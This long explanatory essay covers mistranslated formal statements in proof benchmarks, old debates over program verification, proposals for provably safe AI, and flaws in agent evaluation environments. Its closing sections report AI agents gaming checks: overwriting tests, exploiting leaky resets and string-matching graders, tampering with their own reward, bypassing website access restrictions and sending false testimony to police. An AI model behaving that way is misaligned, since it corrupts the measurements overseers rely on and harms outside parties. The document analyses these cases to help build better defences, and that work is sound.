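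Zhang and colleagues used 227 statements from university textbooks that had no reference translations. An agent based on GPT-5.2, with search tools and access to Lean's error messages, produced translations that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but the two judges accepted translations for only 57.7%. People then reviewed all 67 translations that compiled but were rejected, and confirmed 54 as real errors. The error messages accounted for most of the agent's improvement in compiling. But an agent can get rid of an error message by changing what the theorem says, and nearly half of that improvement consisted of translations that the judges didn't accept.

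Newer models make far fewer mistakes. As the only judge, GPT-5.2 accepted 83% of the translations by both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21% of its own, with one attempt each. A further review found errors in only 4 of the newer models' 54 rejected translations. Opus 5.5 was one of the reviewers, so it was partly checking its own work, but the same review procedure had matched human labels well on other translations. For statements of this length, the judge now seems to make more mistakes than the translators.

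Long statements remain harder. On the 178 problems by Han and colleagues, an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a theorem and proof that compiled in 61.8% of cases, but only 11.2% passed the shadow check. These tasks required a proof as well as a statement, and the model was older than Opus 5.5. The problems also needed an average of 4.5 supporting definitions and results each, while the ProofNet references needed none, so there were more chances for error.

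### What the corrections to miniF2F changed

miniF2F is a benchmark of 488 problems, many from mathematical competitions, each with an informal and a formal statement. Researchers often use it to compare proving programs. Ospanov and colleagues checked every problem by hand and found errors in about 40% of the formal statements. Sixteen were impossible to prove as written, one because of a missing pair of parentheses.

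Many other formal statements were easier than the original problems. One Olympiad problem asks for a proof of an inequality and for when the two sides are equal, but its formal version left out the question about equality. Proving programs that started from the formal statements did worse after the statements were corrected. The strongest, Goedel-V2, fell from 82.0% to 74.2% on the test half of the benchmark.

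The researchers also tested the whole process by giving a system the informal problem and crediting only proofs that matched it. The best combination of translator and prover scored 49.2% before the corrections and 69.7% after. Lean accepted proofs for 77.5% of the problems before and 74.2% after, so the gap between accepted and credited proofs shrank from 28.3 percentage points to 4.5. Some of the gain came from an easier task, because this corrected version supplies answers that competition participants had to find. On a second version, which keeps the competition wording, the same combination scored 61.5%.

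Faulty statements can also lower a score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran two proving programs on 20 statements with proven defects from four datasets, and neither program solved any. After corrections, one solved three and the other solved two. Since errors that raise scores and errors that lower them can cancel out, a plausible overall score is poor evidence that a benchmark is sound.

### When a mistranslation does no harm

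According to Google DeepMind (2024), the proving system AlphaProof and a geometry program together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes AlphaProof as an agent trained on millions of automatically formalized problems. *Alphaproof and the IMO*, a set of student slides by Boulay, Moulin and Chai, gives the figures as 1 million informal problems and 80 million formal ones, which is too many translations for anyone to have checked by hand.

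Nobody had to check that the translations were faithful to use them for training. Suppose a translator drops a condition from an exercise about triangles. The new statement may be easier, harder or false, but it has an exact meaning, and Lean can check a proof of it. If the statement is false, a system can practice by proving its negation. The training was meant to build skill at proving formal statements, and a correct proof of a mistranslated statement is evidence of that skill. The translations still had to be varied and reasonably difficult, because a system would learn little from 80 million statements like the second one about primes.

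The goal at the Olympiad was instead to solve the problems the organizers had set, so a proof of a similar problem would not have counted. Boulay and colleagues note that people translated the 2024 Olympiad problems by hand.

### When the statement matters

In November 2025, Harmonic's system Aristotle proved a Lean version of problem 124 on a website that collects the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), a discussion among Lean users, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that somebody first had to confirm that the statement was correct. Thomas Bloom, who had written up the problem for the website, answered that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked this question in two collections from 1997. But Erdős and three coauthors had asked a harder version in a 1996 paper, and the proof did not appear to address that version.

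Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, which made the problem follow from a known result. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have had the harder version in mind and miswritten it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues call the case a misformalization, but Bloom calls the formalization correct. They disagree about whether a translation should be faithful to what Erdős wrote or to what he meant.

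The surprisingly easy proof revealed the problem. Comparing the Lean statement with the 1997 text wouldn't have, because the condition was missing from the text too. Similar attempts have exposed ordinary translation errors, such as requiring the wrong variable to be nonzero in problem 480. A very short proof of a supposedly hard problem is therefore a good reason to reread the statement.

The proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture announced by the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) in November 2026 shows what a Lean certificate settles. The conjecture concerns polynomials whose variables are each 0 or 1 and whose values lie between 0 and 1. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) explains that every such polynomial has a variable with noticeable influence. If the polynomial has variance v and degree d, changing that variable changes the value, on average, by at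 least a fixed power of v/d, however many variables there are. The result limits how much faster quantum computers can answer yes-or-no questions about random data.

In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he did not yet understand the proof but believed it because it had a Lean certificate and human experts had read and understood it. The certificate rules out a faulty step in the argument, which was a real concern because an attempted proof in 2019 had turned out to be flawed.

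The certificate can't show that the theorem in Lean is the conjecture. For example, the conjecture's bound on influence must not depend on the number of variables. If the Lean statement allowed that dependence, the statement would follow from a standard inequality, and Lean would certify that proof too. A person can rule out this mistake by reading the statement and its definitions. According to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, the physicist Phiala Shanahan studied the Lean formalization, while Jim Halverson, one of the project's leaders, rechecked the proof. Four other researchers wrote a shorter exposition for experts. Readers can learn from it, but not from a certificate, why the conjecture is true and which ideas might work elsewhere.

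Some proofs are too long for anyone to read. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean. At one line per second, day and night, reading the proof would take more than six months. Someone who trusts Lean has to read only the final theorem statement and the definitions it depends on, so the work of checking faithfulness depends on their length rather than the length of the proof. *MechAlign* (2026) describes a tool that collects these dependencies so that an AI agent can look for mismatches with the informal meaning.

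### Specifications for programs

Translating a request for a program into a formal specification means writing its preconditions and postconditions. Many benchmarks of verified code skip this step by supplying the specification. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave models 12,504 formal specifications and asked for code with a proof that the code met each one. The models succeeded on 27% of the tasks in Lean, 44% in Verus (a tool for the programming language Rust) and 82% in Dafny. The languages had different sets of problems, so these rates don't show which is easiest. On an older kind of Dafny task, which asks models only for the verification, success had risen from 68% to 96% within a year.

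Adding a description in ordinary language didn't significantly improve the results, which makes sense because success depended only on the formal specification. A description might reveal that a specification is too weak, but the code would pass whether or not the model addressed the weakness. High scores on this benchmark therefore show that models can meet specifications, but they are little evidence of whether models can write the right ones.

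Other benchmarks include that step. VERINA covers code, specifications and proofs in Lean, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), and *VerifyThisBench* (2025) asks models to generate all three at once. This is closer to what a user without formal training needs, but it lets the model choose what it has to prove. The model could choose a specification as weak as the sorting postcondition that accepts an empty list, so the evaluator has to test the specification separately before the user can rely on the proof.

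## Errors that remain after a proof

The worn damper on the zoo's turnstile caused a failure even though the proof was correct. Several critics of program verification have argued that such failures are to be expected, because a proof only compares a program with a description, and the description can be wrong about what people want or about the world. This suggests that once a program has a proof, requirements and assumptions become the main source of failure. If so, anyone who replaces a judgment with a formal specification should expect most later failures to come from the specification and the assumptions behind it.

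### Two descriptions that agree

In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) argues that a proof of correctness shows only that a program and its specification are compatible. He would call this "relative consistency", and considers the word "correctness" to be "somewhere between misleading and immoral". If an attempted proof fails, the error could as easily be in the specification as in the program.

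The comparison also catches fewer errors if the two descriptions have a common origin. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) point out in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that people on real projects adjust the program and the specification to fit each other. Suppose a programmer misreads "five days in a row" as "five shifts in a row" and writes both the constraint and the scheduling code that way. The proof will succeed because both contain the same mistake. A language model that writes the specification and the code together can do the same.

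*Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979), a set of published letters, includes a stronger version of this objection. Joshua Turner argued that a machine-readable specification is itself a program, about as long as the original and just as likely to contain errors. De Millo and colleagues replied that if the specification were more reliable than the program, there would be no reason to write the program.

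That reply leaves out a difference between specifications and programs, which Smith illustrates with a milk round. The specification might be "make one delivery at each store, driving the shortest possible total distance". This is short and clear, but it doesn't tell the driver where to turn. The program has to find the route, which is much harder and leaves many more chances for error. In *Fetzer*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Crocker (2019) argues on these grounds that an unverified program probably contains far more errors than its formal specification. Crocker adds that specification languages, unlike most programming languages, are designed with safety in mind.

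Neither side gives counts, and the answer probably depends on the task. Sorting and route-finding have short specifications and complicated programs. But De Millo and colleagues mention the French national railroad, whose payroll used more than 3,000 pay rates, including one for uphill and one for downhill. A specification of that payroll has to include every rate, so it can't be much simpler than the program.

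### Wrong about what people want

De Millo and colleagues argue that the step from an informal wish to a formal specification can't itself be formal. Smith gives an example in which the task is hard to misunderstand. A program must split a number C into two factors, and its specification asks for numbers A and B such that A × B = C. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14. It provably meets this specification, but it is useless because it returns 1 and C for every input. The programmer adds the condition that neither factor may be 1, and the next version returns −1 and −14. Requiring both factors to be greater than 1 rules out these answers, but then 13 and every other prime have no answer.

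W. D. Maurer, who taught program verification, largely accepted this premise in a 1979 letter replying to De Millo and colleagues. Maurer agreed that a proof can't replace validation, because "we have no way of proving what users want". A verified program might still send a customer a check for $0.00 if nobody had specified that it shouldn't. But Maurer denied that this makes the proof pointless, since even a perfect specification is no help if the program doesn't meet it.

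In large projects it may also be unclear whose wishes count. In Smith's example, the public wants peace, and the president takes this to mean a strong defense. The defense department takes that to mean nuclear weapons, and the weapons' designers ask for a system to monitor radar signals. Eventually a technician writes a program that distinguishes two volts from four volts on a particular wire. A proof could show that the program makes this distinction correctly, but it would not cover the earlier steps.

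### Wrong about the world

On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, indicated that a large number of Soviet missiles were heading for the United States. People at an informal threat-assessment conference doubted it because international tension was not particularly high, the system was new, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The station had detected its own radar signals reflected from the rising Moon, a possibility the designers had not predicted. An attempt to override the system then failed because an iceberg had cut an undersea telephone cable.

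The warning system had no proof of correctness, but Smith argues that a proof would not have helped. The designers' model of what radar signals could mean left out the Moon. They would have written the specification from the same model, and the program would have met it. In Zave and Jackson's scheme, the error was in the domain assumptions. Van Lamsweerde's method of denying each assumption in turn might have exposed it, but only if someone had first written down the assumption that nothing except a missile returns such a signal.

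Smith also describes a tractor that was halfway across an intersection when the traffic lights turned green for the crossing road. The lights were timed for faster vehicles. More careful designers would make fewer such mistakes, but Smith thinks some will always remain, because a model has to leave things out to be usable. Logicians have a precise theory of how a description relates to a model, but Smith's main point is that nobody has a comparable one for how the model relates to the world.

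In *Program verification*, the philosopher James Fetzer (1988) raises a different problem, the gap between a program's text and the machine that runs it. He distinguishes algorithms, which are logical structures, from programs, which have effects on a physical computer. People can prove things about algorithms, but they can learn how a physical machine behaves only from experience, which never gives certainty. He concludes that verification as a completely reliable guarantee of performance is "not even a theoretical possibility".

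Ten computer scientists (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989) replied angrily in *Editorial Process Verification* that Fetzer was attacking a "straw man", because verification researchers did not promise an absolute guarantee. Fetzer answered that the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare had promised one. Quotations collected by Rapaport (2012), in *Can Programs Be Verified?*, give each side some support. In one, Hoare writes that deductive reasoning from a program's text can in principle reveal all the consequences of running it. In another, he describes confidence in a fully verified system as "limited only by the reliability of the electronics", which leaves the electronics outside the proof.

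Barwise (1989) replies in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* that any application of mathematics to the physical world relies on a model, and its conclusions are only as good as the model's fit to the world. If this reliance on models made program verification impossible, it would make physics impossible too. Barwise adds that models of computers are better than most, because people built the machines and know how they work. In a later online exchange, Fetzer claimed to have always accepted verification as a branch of applied mathematics, which leaves little disagreement except about the word "guarantee".

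Barwise's answer deals with Fetzer's objection better than with Smith's. Engineers know a great deal about how a processor carries out an instruction, but much less about what might reflect a radar signal in Greenland or who might drive across an intersection. Most verified systems are therefore more likely to fail because of a wrong assumption about their surroundings than because of one about the computer.

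### What remains in verified systems

De Millo and colleagues predicted that an automatic verifier would never return "VERIFIED" for a real-life program, and that even if one did, nobody would read the proof. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem by discussing, reusing and reworking its proof, and that a verification is too long and dull for any of that. Maurer replied that people trust compilers, which translate programs into instructions for the computer, without reading those instructions. He expected people to trust verifiers in the same way.

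Maurer was closer to the truth. Aaronson and others now accept computer-checked proofs that are far too long to read, and large verified programs exist. Leslie Lamport wrote on the web page for his own *Letter to the Editor* (1979) that De Millo and colleagues had made excellent observations but drawn some wrong conclusions about verification. Lipton reports in *A Polemical Overreach?* (2019) that the De Millo paper was due to appear in a book of classic papers, although a colleague of the book's editor thought it overreached.

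One of the verified programs is seL4, the kernel of an operating system, which is the central part that other software depends on. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, asked Gerwin Klein, a colleague, what there was left to test in seL4. Klein listed five things:

- code inside the verified kernel that the proof assumes to be correct
- versions of the kernel, with different settings, that the proof doesn't cover
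- whether verified functions do what people expected of them
- speed and other properties related to time
- how the kernel works together with other software

The third item, validation, fits the critics' argument well. So does speed, a familiar omission like the running time missing from the sorting specification. But the first two items point to a problem that the three premises leave out. A "verified" system may contain unverified code with ordinary programming errors in it.

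Testers found such errors in CompCert, a verified compiler for the programming language C. According to Paulson, the bugs were in parts of CompCert that the proof did not cover, and the evidence in general suggests that people don't find bugs in verified code. This is a second-hand report from a supporter of verification, who cosigned one of the 1989 letters responding to Fetzer. It also doesn't show that the verified parts have no errors, only that these testers found none. Still, if proofs made little difference in practice, one would expect testers to find bugs in the verified parts too.

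A buyer who hears that a system is "verified" needs to ask which parts the proof covers, because the word can describe a proof of the whole program or of only its central part. Paulson notes that developers sometimes just assume that less critical functions work, because verifying them is expensive. In 1989, his colleague Avra Cohn criticized claims that exaggerated how much had been verified.

### A larger share of fewer errors

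Nancy Leveson, one of the ten who signed the letter against Fetzer, later wrote in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". Maurer wrote in 1979 that specification bugs usually outnumber program bugs. Neither quotation includes data, and Leveson was writing about accidents while Maurer was writing about bugs, most of which never cause an accident. Maurer's remark doesn't contradict Crocker's, because Maurer counted every way users decided the specification was wrong, including things they had never asked for, while Crocker compared mistakes in a formal specification with mistakes in the code.

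Richard Hill, another of the 1979 correspondents, cited a survey of 69 data-processing organizations by Lientz, Swanson and Tompkins. On average, the organizations spent 48% of their staff hours maintaining and enhancing existing software. Enhancements for users took 40% of that time, and emergency fixes and routine debugging took only 17%. Hill concluded that avoiding wrong specifications was much more urgent than proving that programs meet them.

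The survey supports that conclusion only weakly. An enhancement may correct a misunderstanding, but it may also respond to a wish that nobody had when the project began. The figures also measure hours rather than errors. Hill says that ordinary bugs are typically easy to fix once found, while specification errors often mean rewriting much of the system, so a small number of specification errors could account for many hours.

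Even a reliable figure for the share of errors in specifications would not show whether proofs are worthwhile. Suppose a program has 90 coding errors and 10 specification errors. A proof that covers the whole program removes the 90 coding errors, so specification errors rise from 10% of the total to 100%, while the total falls from 100 to 10. The same applies to the location of errors. All the CompCert bugs that Paulson mentions were in the unverified parts, as one would expect if the proof had removed the others. The proof solved part of the problem, but someone who looked only at where the remaining bugs were might conclude that it had missed the real problem.

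Trying to prove a program correct can also reduce specification errors. Smith objects to the word "correctness" but considers such proofs very useful, because people have to state their model explicitly and often notice mistakes as they do so. But writing a formal specification can also introduce errors. Some are harmless. If the specification wrongly demands something that a good program doesn't do, the proof fails and somebody investigates. The dangerous errors are missing conditions and wrong conditions that the programmer then follows. In the invented example, the proof would still be worthwhile if it introduced five of these dangerous errors, but not if it introduced one hundred.

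A proof can also change what people do. De Millo and colleagues warned of a "Titanic effect", in which designers who believe a system can't fail remove its safeguards, making any failure severe. Their evidence was the programming language Euclid, whose designers made no special provision for handling run-time errors because they expected people to verify every program. A Euclid program might therefore have fewer faults than an ordinary one but cope worse with a false assumption. This is an argument for keeping safeguards alongside the proof, such as the people in the Thule case who knew where Khrushchev was.

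Testing is the main alternative to proof, but unlike a proof, it can miss failures in cases that weren't tested. Paulson points out that an experienced driver can tell from a short test drive how a car will probably handle a steep hill, whereas a car that behaved like software might drive beautifully and then explode when exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. Keles notes in a blog post that researchers still find bugs in SQLite, a database program with millions of tests.

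De Millo and colleagues argued against verification on the grounds that changing one line can break a program, so developers would have to start the proof again after every change. Maurer answered that the unchanged parts of the program still meet their own specifications, so most of the old proof remains valid.

A proof may also cost more than it is worth. In 1979, Maurer offered to prove a two-page check-writing program correct for about $10,000 and admitted that this was not cost-effective. Hill preferred getting a program with two bugs immediately to getting a perfect one a year later. Many developers evidently agreed. In *Software quality*, Cook (2018) recalls Hoare asking why twenty years of pessimistic predictions about unproved software had turned out to be false. Cook writes that systems have since grown far larger and that formal methods have still not become common. So the benefit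 of a proof depends on how many errors testing and other ordinary methods would have left, and on how much harm those errors would do.

### Proofs about AI systems

Proofs are becoming much easier to produce. *A benchmark for vericoding* found that models could already write verified code for most of its Dafny tasks. Galois, a company that works on verification, goes further in *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* and says that AI makes proof abundant, although verified systems remain "rare, expensive, and mostly isolated from one another". As proofs get easier to produce, people can apply them to more ambitious targets, and assumptions about the world will matter more.

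The most ambitious target for proof is the safety of AI systems themselves. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed an approach called "guaranteed safe AI", which has three parts. A world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Smith's argument applies directly, because the verifier checks the system against the other two parts but can't establish whether the specification expresses what people want or whether the world model is accurate.

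Smith describes a computer system that administers drugs and might assume that patients absorb a drug at a rate proportional to their weight. Suppose an AI system chooses the doses, and its developers use this assumption to prove that the amount in a patient's blood never reaches a toxic level. Two patients each weigh 70 kilograms, but one has an illness that doubles the rate of absorption. The system gives both the same dose and poisons the one who is ill, even though the proof contains no mistake.

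The developers could replace the single rate with a range and prove that the dose is safe for every rate within it. This protects more patients, but a wider range means smaller doses, which may be too weak to help the others. The developers also have to decide how wide the range should be, which they can base on measurements from many patients if doctors have used the drug for decades. Developers of an AI system with general access to the internet would need a model of how millions of people and programs might respond to it, and they have much less evidence for building one.

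*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a recorded talk, argues that many papers substantially overstate what formal verification can achieve, though the speaker likes the method and wants it to be one of several approaches. That position is reasonable given the evidence from ordinary software. Proving that an AI system can't write to a particular file depends mostly on facts about a computer, which engineers understand well, but proving that the system will never harm anyone requires a description of nearly everything it might affect.

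People can use experience to correct a wrong model if they survive the errors it causes and notice them. Smith says that people usually accept programs because the programs have worked reliably in their actual setting for some time, and that a proof is at best additional insurance. A hospital can start with low doses, measure the drug in patients' blood, and change the model when the measurements don't match it. In 1985 the United States was planning a missile defense system whose software would have needed an estimated ten million lines or more. That system could not have been corrected this way, because the only full test would have been a nuclear attack.

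## Instrumentation and environments that record outcomes

*Instrumentation* means setting up a task to record its result in a form a program can read, such as the measured level of a drug in a patient's blood, a database entry or the output of a software test. These records provide evidence of whether the task produced the result people specified.

### The parts of an executable environment

AI developers often instrument tasks by building an executable environment, a computer system in which an agent can act and a program can inspect the result. It has five parts:

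- The *starting state* is everything in the system before the agent begins, such as the contents of a database.
- The *permitted actions* are the commands and tools available to the agent.
- The *log* is a record of what the agent did and how the system responded.
- The *final-state check* compares the system with the wanted result after the agent stops.
- The *reset* restores the starting state for the next attempt.

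τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, works this way. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) describes its successor, tau2-bench, in which an agent talks to a simulated customer, follows a written policy, and reads and changes a company's database. There are 50 airline tasks.

Suppose a customer wants to move a flight from Tuesday to Wednesday. The agent looks up the booking with a read-only tool, finds that the policy allows the change, and makes it with a tool that writes to the database. A program then compares the database with the one a correct change would have produced. If they match, the agent passes, and the evaluator restores the original database.

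*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) calls this kind of check "rigorous" and "deterministic", and says that it captures both whether the agent understood the task and whether it took the right actions. The check is deterministic, since the same final database always gets the same verdict. But when the right response is to refuse, passing the check doesn't show that the agent understood the task.

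### An agent that does nothing

The agent passes if it leaves the database in the correct final state. If a customer asks for a ticket change that the policy forbids, the agent should refuse and leave the database unchanged. An agent that never replies also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes this task too.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that such tasks made up 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks. An agent that returned only empty responses therefore scored 38% on the airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. In another 2% of airline tasks, the grading program only searched the agent's reply for text from the database, so an agent could pass by copying the whole database into its reply.

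*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists scores on 50 airline tasks for agents based on models from that year. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54%, GPT-5 30% and DeepSeek R1 10%. GPT-5 may still have served customers at least as well as the silent agent, which fails every customer who is entitled to a change. GPT-5 may have helped many of those customers. Separate scores for requests that should be granted and requests that should be refused would show whether it did.

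UI-Mate required every check to return 0 for the starting state. That rule would have exposed the problem, but it would also have excluded every task in which the agent should refuse. A designer can keep those tasks by requiring the agent to record its refusal, for example by naming the policy rule that forbids the change, so that an agent that does nothing fails.

### What final-state checks miss

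An agent could change the flight correctly but tell the customer the wrong departure time. It could make the change before the customer agreed to it, or cancel the booking and recreate it, risking the seat in between. In each case the final database could still match the reference database, and the agent would pass the check. The check can also be too strict. If two seats would suit the customer equally well but the reference database contains only one, an agent that picks the other fails.

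Zhu and colleagues recommend including every acceptable final state in the reference and checking parts of the system that the agent should have left alone. These checks would catch an agent that changed the right booking and deleted somebody else's, but not one that acted in the wrong order. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* compares the benchmark's own scoring with model judges and with checks made when the agent writes to the database. Checks at that point can catch a change made too early, but they don't cover what the agent tells the customer.

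Other parts of an environment can fail too. Zhu and colleagues examined ten popular agent benchmarks for two properties. *Task validity* means an agent can succeed if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. *Outcome validity* means the check gives a pass if and only if the agent succeeded. Seven of the ten benchmarks had flaws in task validity, and seven in outcome validity.

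KernelBench, which tests whether models can write fast code for graphics processors, had a flawed reset that left correct answers in the processor's memory, where an agent's code could read them. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can attack websites, and one kind of attack makes a database pause by running a SLEEP command. The benchmark searched the database log for that command, so an agent could pass by putting it anywhere in a query, even where it would never run. This flaw raised scores by 32.5 percentage points.

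### Passing tests and acceptable work

In software, researchers can compare a recorded outcome directly with the judgment it replaces. Programmers propose changes to a project as *pull requests*. Automated tests check whether the code works, and a maintainer decides whether to merge the change.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, describes an early comparison of test results and manual review in its *Research Update* (2025). An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, without seeing the tests that human programmers had written for them. It passed the tests in 38% of its attempts. METR then reviewed 15 submissions by hand and judged that none could be merged as they stood. Four of the 15 had passed every test, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had inadequate documentation. METR estimated that a person would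 need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one, while the original maintainers had spent an average of 1.3 hours per task.

Four passing submissions are a very small sample, and the projects' maintainers did not review them. In a larger follow-up in 2026, four active maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests without being told who or what had written them. The pull requests covered 95 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark based on real software issues. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them, so their judgment was noisy too.

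To allow for this, the researchers divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. The adjusted rate was still, on average, 24 percentage points below the pass rate on the tests, which implies that maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed. They rejected some changes for untidy code, and others because they broke another part of the project or didn't solve the problem. The newest models in the study were from 2025, and unlike human contributors, the models had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

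Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI warns that tests taken from pull requests can be too strict, because programmers wrote them to check one particular change rather than every valid solution. In the 2026 follow-up, maintainers also reviewed changes that had failed the tests for 27 problems, and found a valid change for only one of those problems. People had already screened this benchmark for unfair tests, so tests may reject valid changes more often elsewhere. On these tasks, failing the tests was strong evidence that a change was unacceptable, but passing them was much weaker evidence that a maintainer would want it.

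### Outcomes that arrive late

Some results can be recorded only after days or years. A forecast made on Monday that there is a 70% chance of a strike by Friday can't be graded that day, but anyone can check on Saturday whether a strike happened.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. For each question, they picked a random date before betting was due to close and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model gave a probability p. If y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the reward was

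−(p − y)²

which is the negative of a measure called the Brier score. If the event's true probability is q, the expected reward is

−(p − q)² − q(1 − q)

This is highest when p = q, so a model does best on average by reporting the true probability. The term q(1 − q) comes from chance, and no forecaster can reduce it.

Chance makes single rewards misleading. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) points out that a lucky guess may be right and a well-supported forecast wrong. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, a model gives two answers, 0.9 and 1, and the reward is the negative squared error. If the event happens, the overconfident answer gets 0 and the accurate one −0.01. If it doesn't happen, the overconfident answer gets −1 and the accurate one −0.81. Over many such events, the accurate answer averages −0.09 and the overconfident one −0.10,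 because the accurate answer's advantage in the rare case is much larger.

The training procedure behind DeepSeek-R1 removes that advantage. With two answers, dividing by the standard deviation turns any difference between their rewards, large or small, into +1 and −1. The overconfident answer then gets the +1 nine times out of ten, so training pushes the model toward certainty. When Turtel and colleagues used this procedure without safeguards, 39.3% of forecasts fell in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, only 7.9% fell in those tenths, though the model sometimes wrote gibberish or switched between English and Chinese.

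On 1,265 later questions, their best system had a Brier score of 0.190 (lower is better), compared with 0.202 for OpenAI's o1. Polymarket's prices, which are set by people betting on the events, were still well ahead at 0.151.

Developers can avoid most of the wait for outcomes by training on past events. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) froze a collection of news articles at a past date and generated questions about what would happen next. A separate model with access to later news determined the answers. The events happened after the forecasting model's original training data ended, so it couldn't remember them. Training improved its Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 on 293 human-written questions from the forecasting site Metaculus.

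This method depends on keeping later information out, and one article with the wrong date can reveal an answer. The risk is greater when the model does its own research. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian et al., 2026) let a model search the web during training and filtered out pages published after each question's cutoff date. The trained model scored 0.254 on 265 questions, slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256 (lower is better). Answering 50% to every question would score 0.25, so neither result shows much forecasting skill on that set, though training improved the model's calibration by 30–40%. *FutureWorld* (2026) instead uses a live stream of questions whose answers don't exist yet. This rules out such leaks, but researchers must again wait for the outcomes.

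The questions in *Future-as-Label* took between a few days and several weeks to resolve. Training a model on 20-year forecasts in the same way would require a model that had learned nothing about the past 20 years.

Collecting only resolved questions can bias the data. Suppose someone collects resolved questions in 2026, and one is "Will the minister resign before 2030?" It can have resolved already only if the answer is yes. If the minister is still in office, the question remains open and the collector leaves it out. A model trained on such data would learn that ministers nearly always resign. Turtel et al. (2025) therefore limited their test set to questions originally scheduled to close before they assembled it.

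*Future-as-Label* discards any question that the resolving model can't settle with high confidence. It would probably keep "Will the two hospitals merge by March?" but might discard "Will the merger be good for patients?" A good score on the remaining questions is weak evidence of skill at the discarded ones, which a health ministry may most need answered.

Laboratory experiments also return late and noisy results, but unlike elections, they can be repeated. If one reading has a random error with standard deviation σ, the average of n independent readings has a standard error of σ/√n, so halving the error takes four times as many readings. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that the company is giving a first group of research laboratories and manufacturers access to a preview of a shared specification for AI agents that operate physical devices.

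Missing results can also distort training. Suppose a model proposes new versions of an enzyme, and a robot makes each one and measures how fast it works. Some versions fall apart before the robot can test them. If the developers leave these out of training, the model gets no penalty for proposing unstable enzymes. If they record every missing result as zero, a fault in the robot can count against a good design.

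### Measurement tampering

*Measurement tampering* means changing a reading without changing what it is supposed to measure. For example, a ward manager could delete slow responses from the call-button log. The recorded waiting time would fall, but nurses would reach patients no sooner. Tampering differs from conversion loss, which can occur even when every reading is accurate.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) provided four text datasets in which each example includes several measurements of whether an outcome occurred. In the trusted examples, overseers understand the actions and their effects well enough to rule out tampering. In the others, every measurement may indicate success because the outcome occurred or because the AI system manipulated them all. A detection method has to distinguish these two cases without being told whether the outcome occurred. Adding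 another sensor helps only if the system can't manipulate it too.

Tampering can be very simple. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive that agents could write to. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could overwrite the tests without the password. An agent that replaced them with a check that 1 equals 1 would score 100% without doing any of the jobs.

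Flawed environments can also teach a model to tamper. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments that allowed cheating. In later simulations, the model was willing to tamper with its own reward function and attacked simulated systems belonging to other organizations. The same model before this training and several publicly available models misbehaved less. In an April 2026 review, Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in its regular training mix for problems including cheating, broken tasks and wrong settings.

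An obvious precaution is to keep the tests, logs and reward calculation on a machine that the agent can't change.

### The boundary of the sandbox

A *sandbox* is an isolated computing environment. It can keep an agent away from the measuring equipment and also protects outsiders from the agent. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes what Claude did when it could reach real websites. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had identified had minimal real-world impact.

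*Anthropic coupe l’accès à Internet de ses IA pendant leurs tests* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police false testimony about an unsolved murder during a test. Nobody noticed for two months. A final-state check on the assigned task would not have caught the false testimony, because the main record of it was in a police system that the evaluator's program didn't read. Anthropic has since cut off internet access for all its internal evaluations.

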